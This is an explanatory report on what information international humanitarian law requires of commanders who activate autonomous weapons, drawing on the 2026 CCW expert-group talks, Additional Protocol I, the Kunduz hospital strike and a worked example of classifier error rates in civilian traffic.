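# Information requirements for human decisions to attack with autonomous weapons

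## Autonomous weapons and the human decision to attack

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. United Nations texts usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS). In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and notes that an AWS need not contain any artificial intelligence.

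With all of these weapons, a person decides to attack before the weapon finds the specific target it will hit. The decision-maker, meaning the commander or operator who authorises or activates the attack and is accountable for it, therefore decides without knowing exactly what the weapon will strike, where or when. One proposed safeguard is an information standard, a legal or political rule requiring the decision-maker to have adequate information before the attack. How much such a rule could help depends greatly on how the weapons work.

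### From activation to engagement

Well before launch, designers and operators build a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon will treat as a target. It might be the radar signature of a type of vehicle, or the speed and heading of an incoming rocket. In *'Target profiles' as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, Moyes (2019) described these profiles as technically necessary for any system that finds and strikes targets by itself, and as the basis for operators' understanding of what the system can do.

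A person then activates the weapon, after which it may select and engage targets on its own. Its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals in the surroundings, and its software or fuse compares the readings with the target profile. If the match is good enough, the weapon applies force. Each application of force against a target is an engagement. Some weapons can carry out many engagements after a single activation, while others destroy themselves in the first.

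Air defence is the most familiar case. The Phalanx gun has protected US Navy ships since 1980. According to Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at threats, then checks whether it has hit them, all without operator input during the engagement. The Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM) does similar work for military bases on land. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (ICRC, 2016), the report of an expert meeting, includes a speaker's account of how C-RAM works. The commander decides when to switch it on, watches throughout and can switch it off. Its computer receives constant updates on civilian flight paths and friendly aircraft, and uses them to work out the zones in which it will fire. Within those zones, the system detects, tracks and attacks incoming rounds, using bullets that destroy themselves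 if they miss.

The speaker said that nobody had reported civilian harm from C-RAM in eleven years. When participants asked whether a human had time to intervene, they were told that the system ran only for limited periods. This reduces exposure but does not give anyone more time to react. Another speaker said that Iron Dome, a comparable Israeli system, had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats.

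A loitering munition works on the same principle but can search a much larger area. It is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes one of them, Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Its users can launch it into a designated area without prior intelligence on where any target is. The Harpy circles, listens for radar emissions and compares them with a stored library of signatures from hostile air-defence systems. It dives at the radar if it confirms a match, but breaks off the attack if the radar stops emitting. People decided beforehand that active enemy radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and set the confidence required for a match, but the weapon selects which radar to attack.

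Most autonomous weapons in service are closer to C-RAM than to the Harpy. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. It says this is changing as militaries take an interest in swarms, offensive loitering munitions and a wider range of targets.

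### What the decision-maker no longer knows

By comparison, the operator of a remotely piloted aircraft may be thousands of kilometres away, but she is watching a particular truck on a screen. She decides that it is a military target, looks at the street around it, and fires now or waits for a bus to pass. She may be wrong about the truck, but she has a specific object to check before she fires.

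A person who launches a Harpy does not have a specific target in view. According to the ICRC, users of an autonomous weapon system (AWS) do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or precisely when and where it will happen. A decision-maker who does not know the place and time of a strike cannot count the civilians nearby or say whether a school will be full or empty. A radar parked beside an apartment block may emit the same signal as one alone on a hill, and a weapon that matches only signals will treat them the same way.

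A commander using C-RAM also does not know exactly what the system will fire at or when, but this matters less because the base is fixed, the system fires into known airspace, and the target profile describes objects that civilians do not normally fly. A weapon's autonomy alone is therefore a poor guide to how well informed the decision-maker is. The size of the area, the length of the mission and the kind of target probably matter more.

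Hardware alone does not determine whether a weapon is autonomous. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a US statement to the Geneva talks on these weapons, gives the example of a missile that can recognise and engage enemy tanks. If an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, US practice classes the missile as semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same missile to loiter over an area and find tanks for itself, it becomes an autonomous weapon. The two uses differ in what the operator knows at launch.

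### Software that recommends targets

Much of the public argument about AI in war concerns decision support rather than autonomous weapons. Decision-support software analyses intelligence and proposes targets, and a person approves each one before anyone fires. Sari gives three examples. Project Maven, an American programme, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite imagery. Anduril's Lattice combines data from many sensors into one operating picture. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data, and raises an alert when, for instance, a flagged phone appears at a particular address. None of these systems applies force, and at least one human decision always comes between their output and an attack. An autonomous weapon applies force itself and so falls under the law on weapons.

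Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems both create information problems, but for different reasons. With an autonomous weapon, the person decides before the target has appeared, so some of the facts do not exist yet. With decision support, the target exists and could in principle be checked, but the approving officer mostly sees the software's interpretation of it. For example, an alert may match a phone to an address without showing who is holding the phone. Sari warns that such tools may reduce the operator's role to confirming the software's proposals. The operator then has a specific target, time and place, but may still know little about the target.

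### The legal rules and the forums

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, asks three things of an attacker that bear on all this.

- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
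- Precautions in attack: those who plan or decide upon an attack must take feasible steps to spare civilians, which includes checking that the target is a military one.

Each rule calls for a judgement about facts, and lawyers disagree about whether a person can complete that judgement when activating the weapon. The ICRC holds that users must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful. Sari replies that there is no specific target to verify before the weapon has found anything.

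States have discussed new rules mainly in Geneva, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular types of weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties can add another protocol, which would bind the states that accept it, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block it.

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE) cannot make law. From 2023, its mandate was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed on such a text in September 2026. Turkey joined them on the stated understanding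 that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to the United Nations transcript of the final day.

The report went to the CCW's Review Conference in November, which could have opened treaty negotiations but did not. Magnus Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused the word "negotiate", and the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It is still undecided whether that instrument will be binding.

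The UN General Assembly includes every UN member and can act by majority vote. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are recommendations, and those of 2023 and 2024 repeated that IHL applies to these weapons. The Assembly can also convene treaty negotiations outside the CCW, where no single state would have a veto. A treaty made that way would bind only the states that joined it, and the main military powers might well stay out.

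### The 2026 characterization

The GGE's report also contains the closest thing to an agreed description of the weapons. Paragraph 25 describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination counts as a LAWS if it can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

Before the group adopted the paragraph, its Dutch Chair stated several understandings, which are recorded in the United Nations transcript. One was that a system is classified by what it can do, regardless of what it was designed for. A C-RAM gun is meant to shoot down mortar rounds but can presumably also bring down a crewed aircraft, so it would seem to fall within the category. The Chair also explained that a weapon stays in the category if people fix only a class of targets and the weapon selects from within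 it, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as one particular enemy formation.

The second half of that line worried several delegations. In a session earlier in the week, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland called it a loophole because an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer and farther the weapon travels. Bangladesh wanted the words "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine every target in the group.

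*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari's post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, criticises other words in the paragraph, first "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that merely helps. His example is a military weather station that feeds data to a missile battery, when the battery can fire without the station. The Chair maintained that the new wording means the same and avoids terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this. In a network of sensors, processors and launchers, one node may spot a target, another validate it and a third fire, and the nodes may swap roles as circumstances change, so it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon system.

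Sari's second objection is to the word "capable". Read literally, it could cover any sensor or processor that might contribute to an autonomous strike. States might then owe a legal review, which checks whether a new weapon's use would break international law, for things that are not weapons. Sari accepts that this breadth is not necessarily a flaw, but he thinks the group left open whether it intended the word to be so broad.

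The first objection seems more serious for an information standard. A commander can study a Harpy, which carries its sensor, library and warhead in one airframe. If the parts that will identify the target may change during the attack, it is hard to say what the commander should have studied. Sari's earlier proposal may help more than any list of verbs. In the Lieber Institute piece, published days before the final session, he argued that people and machines share both identification and selection even in a truly autonomous weapon, so the useful question is which tasks people finish before activation and which they hand over. He wanted the group to drop "identify" for that reason, but it kept the word.

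### The question for an information standard

In 2013, before these drafting disputes, Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision on legal reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" for what it thought states should require over individual attacks. The phrase spread quickly, although its meaning is still disputed, and the GGE's drafts use "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In a 2016 paper, which the Future of Life Institute has summarised, Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes listed accurate information for the user among the elements of such control, along with predictable technology and the ability to intervene in time.

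The United States, which does not favor the phrase, has raised a similar problem. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), it asked when IHL allows a decision-maker to rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective. An information standard would address this by specifying what a person must know about the weapon, the targets it may find and the place it will search before she may lawfully activate it and leave the rest to the machine.

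## What the law of war already requires an attacker to know

IHL already obliges attackers to gather information before they attack, although no treaty uses the term "adequate information". The duties come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs wars between states. Most are in Article 57, on precautions in attack, and two rules for cases of doubt are in Articles 50 and 52.

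### Article 57 and the rules on doubt

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), the people planning or deciding on an attack must do everything feasible to check that their target is a military objective, and not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as a hospital. Recognising an object may not be enough, because Article 52(2) counts it as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank is military by nature, but a school may become a military objective when soldiers occupy it, so an attacker has to find out whether they are there now.

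How much an attacker must check depends on what is feasible, which the CCW's protocols define as practically possible in the circumstances. A patrol under fire can do less than a planning staff with a week to prepare. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which is influential but not binding, states that planners may rely on reports from others, but that if they have even slight doubt they must ask for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance.

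Under the proportionality rule in Article 57(2)(a)(iii), an attacker must weigh expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage. Both are forecasts, and to make them the attacker needs some idea of who is near the target, what the weapon will do to them and how much losing the target would weaken the enemy. The clause does not separately require anyone to collect this information.

After the decision, Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Those words alone do not oblige anyone to keep checking, but Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway relied on that duty in the GGE on 1 September 2026 when it objected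 to a draft sentence that seemed to treat a determination made before activation as always sufficient. Norway argued that constant care requires people to reassess as circumstances change.

If an attacker remains unsure whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) is narrower and covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If attackers doubt whether the enemy is using one of these for military action, they must presume that it is not.

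Neither article states how much doubt is enough. Taken literally, Article 50(1) would rule out many attacks that armies regard as lawful, since commanders are rarely certain. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the article applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information available. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops under his command. France later made a similar declaration about the safety of troops.

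### States outside the treaty

The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Türkiye and Iran are not parties to Additional Protocol I. This matters for autonomous weapons because Israel makes the Harpy and the United States operates the Phalanx. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the GGE on 2 September 2026 that a text for all states should not import language from a treaty Türkiye has not joined. It was objecting to a paragraph on legal reviews, but it could object to wording from Article 57 of the Protocol on the same grounds.

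Customary law, the general practice that states accept as law, also binds these states. *Precautions in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary IHL, found that state practice has made constant care and feasible precautions a customary rule. Rule 16 repeats the duty to verify targets, and Rule 19 repeats the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Rule 18 fills a gap in the treaty's wording by requiring each party to do everything feasible to assess whether an attack may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. This amounts to an express duty to seek information about proportionality.

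The rules on doubt are less clearly customary law. In its 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War, the US Department of Defense denied that Article 52(3) reflected customary law. It complained that the article shifts the burden of establishing how a building is being used from the defender, who controls the building and knows its use, to the attacker, who does not. The first edition of the department's *Law of War Manual* (2015) also denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status.

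The department reversed much of this in July 2023. The updated manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. It also requires them to take feasible precautions to verify targets. The change brought the rules of the largest military outside the treaty close to Articles 50 and 52. The manual sets no fixed threshold for how strong the information must be.

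### How courts and states judge the decision

Courts judge an attacker by how the situation looked to him when he decided to attack. The usual authority is the *Hostages* case, which an American military tribunal at Nuremberg decided in 1948. Lothar Rendulic commanded German forces retreating across northern Norway in late 1944. Fearing that Soviet troops would pursue him, he ordered the destruction of towns and villages in Finnmark and the removal of their inhabitants. They did not pursue him. The tribunal accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction might well have been unnecessary, but held that it had to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". It acquitted him on this charge and convicted him on others.

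Lawyers now call this the Rendulic rule. The tribunal protected a commander who reached a faulty conclusion by exercising judgement after considering "all the factors and existing possibilities". A commander who had not considered them would have a much weaker case, though lawyers often quote the rule as if an honest belief were enough.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) put the test in more objective terms in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The judges also turned the rules on doubt into a test of reasonable belief. An attacker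 may not fire at a person if it is unreasonable, given the attacker's circumstances and information, to believe that the person is a combatant.

The two halves of the Galić test do not quite fit together. "Reasonably well-informed" suggests that some level of knowledge is expected, whereas "the information available" means whatever information the attacker has access to, however little. The judges did not have to say what happens if the available information is too poor to make anyone reasonably well informed, because the case concerned the sniping and shelling of a city that the attackers had watched from the surrounding hills for months.

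Many states protected their commanders from being judged in hindsight when they joined the Protocol. The United Kingdom declared that commanders have to base their decisions on their assessment of information from all sources "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". Germany's 1991 declaration explicitly excluded hindsight. Austria, which ratified in 1982, made the decisive factor the information "actually available" to the commander. The British wording more clearly covers reports that a commander could have obtained by asking, while Austria's can be read as covering only what the commander had already received.

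### The missing minimum

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires a commander to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it does not specify how much she must verify before she may fire. Suppose she has a day-old report that an enemy headquarters occupies a building in a town. Bad weather has grounded her drones, and she questions everyone she can reach but learns nothing more. She has arguably met the requirement, though she has verified very little.

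Other rules partly make up for this. If the building is a house and she doubts that the enemy is using it, Article 52(3) forbids the attack. Under the Galić test she needs a reasonable belief that the target is military, and an outdated report may not support one. The law therefore does seem to require a minimum level of knowledge about the target's status, although nobody has defined that level.

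No rule requires an attacker who is unsure whether ten or two hundred civilians are near the target to assume the higher number, and no rule on doubt covers the behaviour of the weapon. The attacker must form an expectation of the harm, but the treaty sets no standard for the evidence behind it. With crewed weapons the problem is often manageable, because someone usually has a particular place to examine. The user of a loitering munition often has no such place, so the number of civilians nearby is what that user is least likely to know, and the rules on doubt help least there.

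### Whether the law implies a minimum

The ICRC thinks the law already demands more than effort. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the GGE on 1 September 2026 that existing law requires anyone using a weapon to be able to anticipate, direct and limit its effects, and it denied that this was a new standard. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, similarly states that the user needs enough control to have "reasonable certainty about the effects" in an attack and to limit those effects as IHL requires.

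The argument for this view starts from the proportionality rule, which forbids disproportionate attacks rather than only requiring an effort to avoid them. An attacker can obey it only by estimating the harm in advance. If the weapon's effects are too unpredictable to estimate, she cannot tell whether the attack is prohibited and ought not to launch it. Pakistan made a related point on 2 September, saying that a person must be able to anticipate a weapon's behaviour to determine from its anticipated effects that an attack will be lawful.

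Paragraph 32 of the GGE's June 2026 draft would have prohibited the use of a LAWS if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited, as IHL requires, in the circumstances of use. The final report omitted this clause, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly 한겨레21.

On 2 September, Israel gave the fullest argument against requiring attackers to anticipate a weapon's effects. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that IHL requires reasonable efforts to assess expected collateral damage, using information reasonably available before the attack. In Israel's view, being unable to anticipate a weapon's effects does not make its use unlawful under IHL. Israel wanted to delete "anticipated" and keep "limited", the word in Article 51(4)(c) of the Protocol, which bans weapons and methods whose effects cannot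 be limited as the Protocol requires. The delegate said that the unexpected often happens on the battlefield, so a requirement to anticipate effects would be impossible to implement.

Austria answered later that day that the prohibition fully reflected the basic principles of IHL, had been in the text for a long time and had not been questioned by any delegation. The last claim seems inconsistent with the same transcript. Earlier that morning the United States had called paragraph 32 unclear and repetitive, and said that it had consistently taken this position. But its objection was milder than Israel's. The United States said it could work with the concepts of limiting and anticipating, but opposed a separate prohibition because, it said, existing ones already covered the matter.

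Israel is right that Article 51(4)(c) does not contain the word "anticipate". Its appeal to surprise is less convincing, because commanders can be wrong about what will happen and still have had a sound basis for their estimate. Singapore, which wanted to keep the word "anticipated" in a neighbouring paragraph, had explained the day before that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction". On that understanding, an unexpected bus on the road does not make an attack unlawful, but the situation is different if the user had no basis for any estimate.

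Israel refused to make foresight of the effects a condition of lawful use, but it was willing to say that states should ensure some predictability. Its proposed wording for another paragraph would have had states ensure that these weapons identify, select and engage targets in a "sufficiently predictable and reliable manner".

The ICRC's reading seems better when an attacker has no basis for an expectation about harm. She cannot honestly apply a rule about expected harm, and Israel's own formula would still require her to make a reasonable effort to assess it. But attackers usually have some information, and the implied minimum does not specify whether a six-hour-old photograph or a test in a different climate is enough. The phrase "reasonable certainty" comes from Boulanin and colleagues and appears in no article of the Protocol. An information standard could specify what is enough, even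 if the ICRC is correct about the existing law.

### Whether ignorance pays

If the law judges people on the information they had, a commander might seem legally safer with less of it. For example, a commander who never orders reconnaissance will have no photograph of a school that could be used as evidence in court. Pakistan raised a version of this worry on 1 September, arguing that if giving effect to human judgement means only acting with care and diligence, a diligent commander has met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing".

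The law partly specifies what an attacker must find out. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. That includes asking for information, so a commander who could easily have checked and did not has breached it. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor wrote that a commander must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system" and direct his forces to use available technical means to identify targets. On this view, a commander cannot use a lack of information as an excuse if he should have prevented it.

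Criminal liability is narrower. The Galić judges held that the crime of attacking civilians covers recklessness but excludes mere negligence. A commander who sees a serious risk that the target is civilian and attacks anyway may go to prison. One who carelessly fails to notice the risk probably will not, so ignorance can give him some protection, although his state may still be responsible for the breach.

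Procurement may matter more than either with autonomous weapons. A military can buy a munition with no video link, so that its users never receive pictures from the target area. If someone later asks what information was reasonably available to them, the answer is very little. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons, so a commander who also has a munition with a camera may have to use that one. The article constrains the commander much less if the armed force bought only munitions without cameras. The United States told the GGE on 2 September that IHL contains no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" and that any such duty needs a link to the rules on attack. An information standard could provide that link by requiring commanders to know particular facts before they decide to attack. A military that had left its commanders unable to learn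 those facts would then have to forgo the attack or buy a different weapon.

### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. MSF counted 42 dead. The weapon was not autonomous, and a full crew was looking at the building. The strike is useful here because two sources show in unusual detail what people knew and when: US Central Command's investigation, released in redacted form in April 2016, and an earlier briefing by the American commander in Afghanistan.

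MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to US forces days earlier, and the hospital was on the military's no-strike list. The crew took off early to respond to a report of troops in combat, without their normal briefing or the list. In flight, the aircraft's electronic link failed, so the crew could no longer send video or exchange electronic messages. They then moved about eight miles away because they believed someone had fired a missile at them, and at that distance their targeting systems were less accurate.

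Afghan forces had asked for a strike on an intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had reportedly taken. When the crew entered its coordinates, their sensors pointed to an open field. The crew looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description they had received, and found the hospital. Later the aircraft moved closer and the same coordinates correctly indicated the headquarters, but the crew kept to the building they had chosen, although they had seen no hostile activity there. The American ground commander who authorised the strike could not see either building.

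About a minute before firing, the gunship's crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. The headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on it. The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF reached an officer at Bagram by telephone at 2:20. Commanders did not realize the mistake until 2:37, after the aircraft had stopped firing.

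Customary law governed this strike. Additional Protocol I did not apply as a treaty, because the United States is not a party to it and the war was no longer between states. The ICRC's casebook describes customary law on the conduct of hostilities as parallel to the Protocol in both international and non-international conflicts.

The first failure was in verification. The mismatch between the coordinates and the building should have prompted the crew to check further, and it would very probably have been feasible to radio Bagram and ask for the location to be compared with the list. The absence of hostile activity should have increased their doubt. Article 52(3), if it reflects custom, would have required them to presume that a building normally used as a hospital was not being used for military action. But that presumption helps only an attacker who knows that the building is civilian, and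 the crew did not know this. The proportionality assessment was also worthless, because they counted the people inside as enemy fighters. Commanders should have suspended the strike once MSF telephoned, but the message took too long to reach anyone who understood it.

The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The military disciplined sixteen people but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that nobody had knowingly attacked a hospital. Some lawyers objected that recklessness can be enough for a war crime, and MSF wanted an independent inquiry.

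Existing law already prohibited what happened at Kunduz, so a new rule repeating that attackers must verify their targets would have added little. A more specific information standard might have changed the outcome, such as one that forbade the ground commander and the crew to attack a building until someone had compared its coordinates with a current no-strike list and confirmed the result. A crew without the list or a working data link would have had to wait for an answer by radio, and could not have treated silence from Bagram as approval. The headquarters had the coordinates and the list, so comparing them would have shown that the building was a hospital.

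Such a rule would be easier to apply under pressure than a duty to do "everything feasible", because a crew can tell whether it has received a confirmation. It would also delay attacks, sometimes when soldiers are under fire, and militaries would almost certainly insist on an exception for emergencies. At Kunduz, the gunship had left without the list because of a report of troops in combat.

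## What a decision-maker would need to know about target, weapon and place

At Kunduz the missing fact was an entry on a list held by the headquarters at Bagram. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon depends on facts held by many more people, some of whom finished their work years earlier. Suppose she wants to send a loitering munition to destroy enemy armoured vehicles moving through a district of farms and small towns. She needs to know what the munition will treat as a target, how often it gets this wrong, what its warhead does, who is in the district and how much the attack would help her side. She also needs to know which of these questions nobody has answered.

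### What fits the target profile

A target profile covers the things an attacker means to hit and anything else that produces the same sensor readings. Moyes illustrates this with landmines in Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019). A soldier will set off an anti-personnel mine that explodes under more than 10 kilograms, but so will a child or a goat. Most people on foot won't set off an anti-vehicle mine with a 150-kilogram threshold, but a tractor will. A weapon triggered by sound that matches a recording of one particular warship will seldom react to anything else.

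The commander's munition might identify targets by the heat of vehicle engines. If she does not know that civilian cars also fit this profile, she cannot estimate civilian harm or tell whether the munition can distinguish cars from tanks. With a narrower profile, the munition would hit fewer cars but would probably also miss some tanks.

Engineers choose the profile's features during development, and testers find out what else triggers the weapon. Mission planners may later load a profile for one operation. The person who activates the weapon usually learns all this from training, manuals and the planners' briefing. Moyes expects her to know the practical consequences of the sensor values but not the values themselves, so she depends on the testers having looked for those consequences. He warns against testing an engine-heat sensor only on armoured vehicles and then telling commanders that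 it targets armoured vehicles, which would mislead them even if the testers reported their results correctly.

A weapon can also recognise an object correctly and still strike something civilian. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike, with no change in its appearance. The commander therefore has to know how reliably an object's appearance indicates its legal status. Appearance is almost enough for tanks, warships and military radars, because these are military objectives by nature, but not for a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed. The ICRC points out that fleeing civilians may be driving similar trucks. It wants a treaty to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

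Designers could add a second profile for things that should stop an attack, such as the emblem on an ambulance. Moyes is sceptical because many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, their markings are not always visible, and the commander would have to understand both profiles and how they interact. He suggests that users estimate civilian harm without assuming that such a feature will work. Boulanin and colleagues are more open to programmed limits, including a no-strike list of schools and hospitals. The two views are compatible, because a weapon can use coordinates to avoid a listed hospital without having to detect the hospital's markings.

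### Errors and effects

A weapon that classifies objects can miss a real target or flag something that is not one. The commander needs to know how often each error happens, because a miss reduces the military advantage and a false alarm may kill civilians. Testers have these figures, which are hard to measure well, and pass them to the legal reviewers and whoever writes the manual.

The figures apply only to conditions like those of the tests. The ICRC wants users to understand how darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures affect the sensors and software. It compares this with precision-guided bombs, where an attacker has to know whether the bomb follows a laser, which smoke can defeat, or GPS, which false satellite signals can defeat. To use the testers' error rate, the commander therefore also needs information that didn't exist when they wrote their report, namely today's weather forecast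 and her intelligence staff's assessment of the enemy's jamming and decoys.

The decision-maker must also know what happens when the weapon fires. Boulanin and colleagues would expect her to know the type and number of munitions it can deliver. Some warheads spread blast and fragments over a wide area, while others send a single projectile into the target. The Trophy system, which a speaker described at the ICRC's 2016 meeting, protects armoured vehicles by firing small metal balls at incoming rockets. If people are walking beside the vehicle, the crew would want to know how far those balls travel.

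Munitions testers measure a weapon's effects, and targeting staff can use the results to estimate the danger around an aim point. A loitering munition has no aim point at launch, so the staff must consider every place where it might find a vehicle, including beside a fuel depot or outside a clinic. The ICRC also counts indirect harm that the attacker can reasonably foresee, so the staff need to know about the power lines and water pipes in the district.

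### Who and what is in the area

Intelligence staff normally hold the information about the place, which comes from drones, patrols, intercepted communications and local contacts. Boulanin and colleagues consider how predictable the surroundings are, how well the users can observe them, whether the users can keep civilians out, and how much the enemy can interfere. A stretch of open sea may be favourable in all four respects. In the commander's district, the surroundings are hard to predict and civilians are hard to keep out, and the enemy may make observation difficult by jamming the munition's video link.

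An attacker can sometimes make the place simpler, for example by closing a road or fencing off an area. She then needs to know whether the barrier is still there. Moyes notes that fences around minefields have decayed and that the soldiers watching them have had to flee.

Some of this information goes directly into the weapon. C-RAM's computer, for example, receives civilian flight paths automatically. Nobody keeps an equivalent record of farm traffic, so the commander will more likely get a briefing and a map, which start to go out of date as soon as the staff finish them. She also needs to know how many civilian vehicles there are, so a briefing with only the words "civilian vehicles present" is not enough.

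### Why an error rate is not enough

Moyes observes that a weapon's chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. To see how large the effect can be, suppose that the munition's classifier detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones as military. The commander might use it in a quiet district or one busy with civilian traffic, each with ten military vehicles.

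| | Quiet district | Busy district |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 200 | 2,000 |
| Military vehicles | 10 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles | 190 | 1,990 |
| Military vehicles flagged, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged, on average | 3.8 | 39.8 |
| Military share of all flagged vehicles | 71% | 19% |

The classifier has the same error rates in both districts, but in the busy one, four out of five vehicles it flags are civilian, because 2% of the many civilian vehicles there is more than 95% of the few military ones. If the munition has a single warhead and attacks the first vehicle it flags, it will probably hit a civilian one. If the commander sends enough munitions to strike everything they flag, she can expect to destroy nine or ten military vehicles and about forty civilian ones.

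The same calculation can be written as a ratio:

military vehicles flagged ÷ civilian vehicles flagged = (0.95 ÷ 0.02) × (military vehicles present ÷ civilian vehicles present)

The testers supply the first bracket, which equals 47.5, and the intelligence staff supply the second. With ten military vehicles in the area, a flagged vehicle is as likely to be civilian as military once there are 475 civilian vehicles. Engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.2% to bring the chance that a flagged vehicle in the busy district is military back to 71%. The commander could achieve much the same by waiting until most of the civilian traffic has left, provided the military vehicles stay and the classifier works as well at night.

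An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which civilian vehicles the classifier mistakes for military ones. Suppose utility trucks made up 5% of the civilian vehicles in the tests and caused every false alarm. The classifier then flags 40% of such trucks. If they make up a quarter of the civilian traffic in the quiet district, the false-alarm rate there is 10%, and the military share of flagged vehicles falls from 71% to 33%. So the commander needs both the errors and the local traffic broken down by the same vehicle types.

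A commander who knew that only 19% of flagged vehicles were military could hardly claim a reasonable belief that the munition would strike a military target. If 71% were military, the claim would be less clear-cut, because the law sets no percentage. Even a vehicle correctly flagged as military may be protected from attack, as an army ambulance is.

If a rule only required developers to disclose their error rates, the commander would get the same two numbers for both districts. Someone has to combine those numbers with a count of the local traffic before the attack. Neither the testers nor the intelligence staff can do this alone, and a busy commander may not think to ask for it.

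### The military advantage and what remains unknown

The commander and her headquarters usually know best what an attack is meant to achieve. A junior officer who activates the weapon has to learn this purpose from his orders, which do not always state it. The value of a target changes with the plan. For example, a bridge-laying vehicle may be very valuable before a river crossing and of little value afterwards.

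When a weapon can strike several times, its user also has to know whether she may judge the proportionality of the strikes together. The ICRC would allow this if the strikes belong to one operation with defined limits, such as when a group of loitering weapons attacks radars as part of a larger assault on the enemy's air defences. Otherwise, she must weigh each strike separately against the civilian harm.

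The error rate and the traffic also affect the expected military advantage. A munition with one warhead and a 19% chance of hitting a military vehicle offers, on average, about a fifth of the advantage of a certain hit. A commander who counts the full value of a destroyed tank will overestimate the attack's expected advantage.

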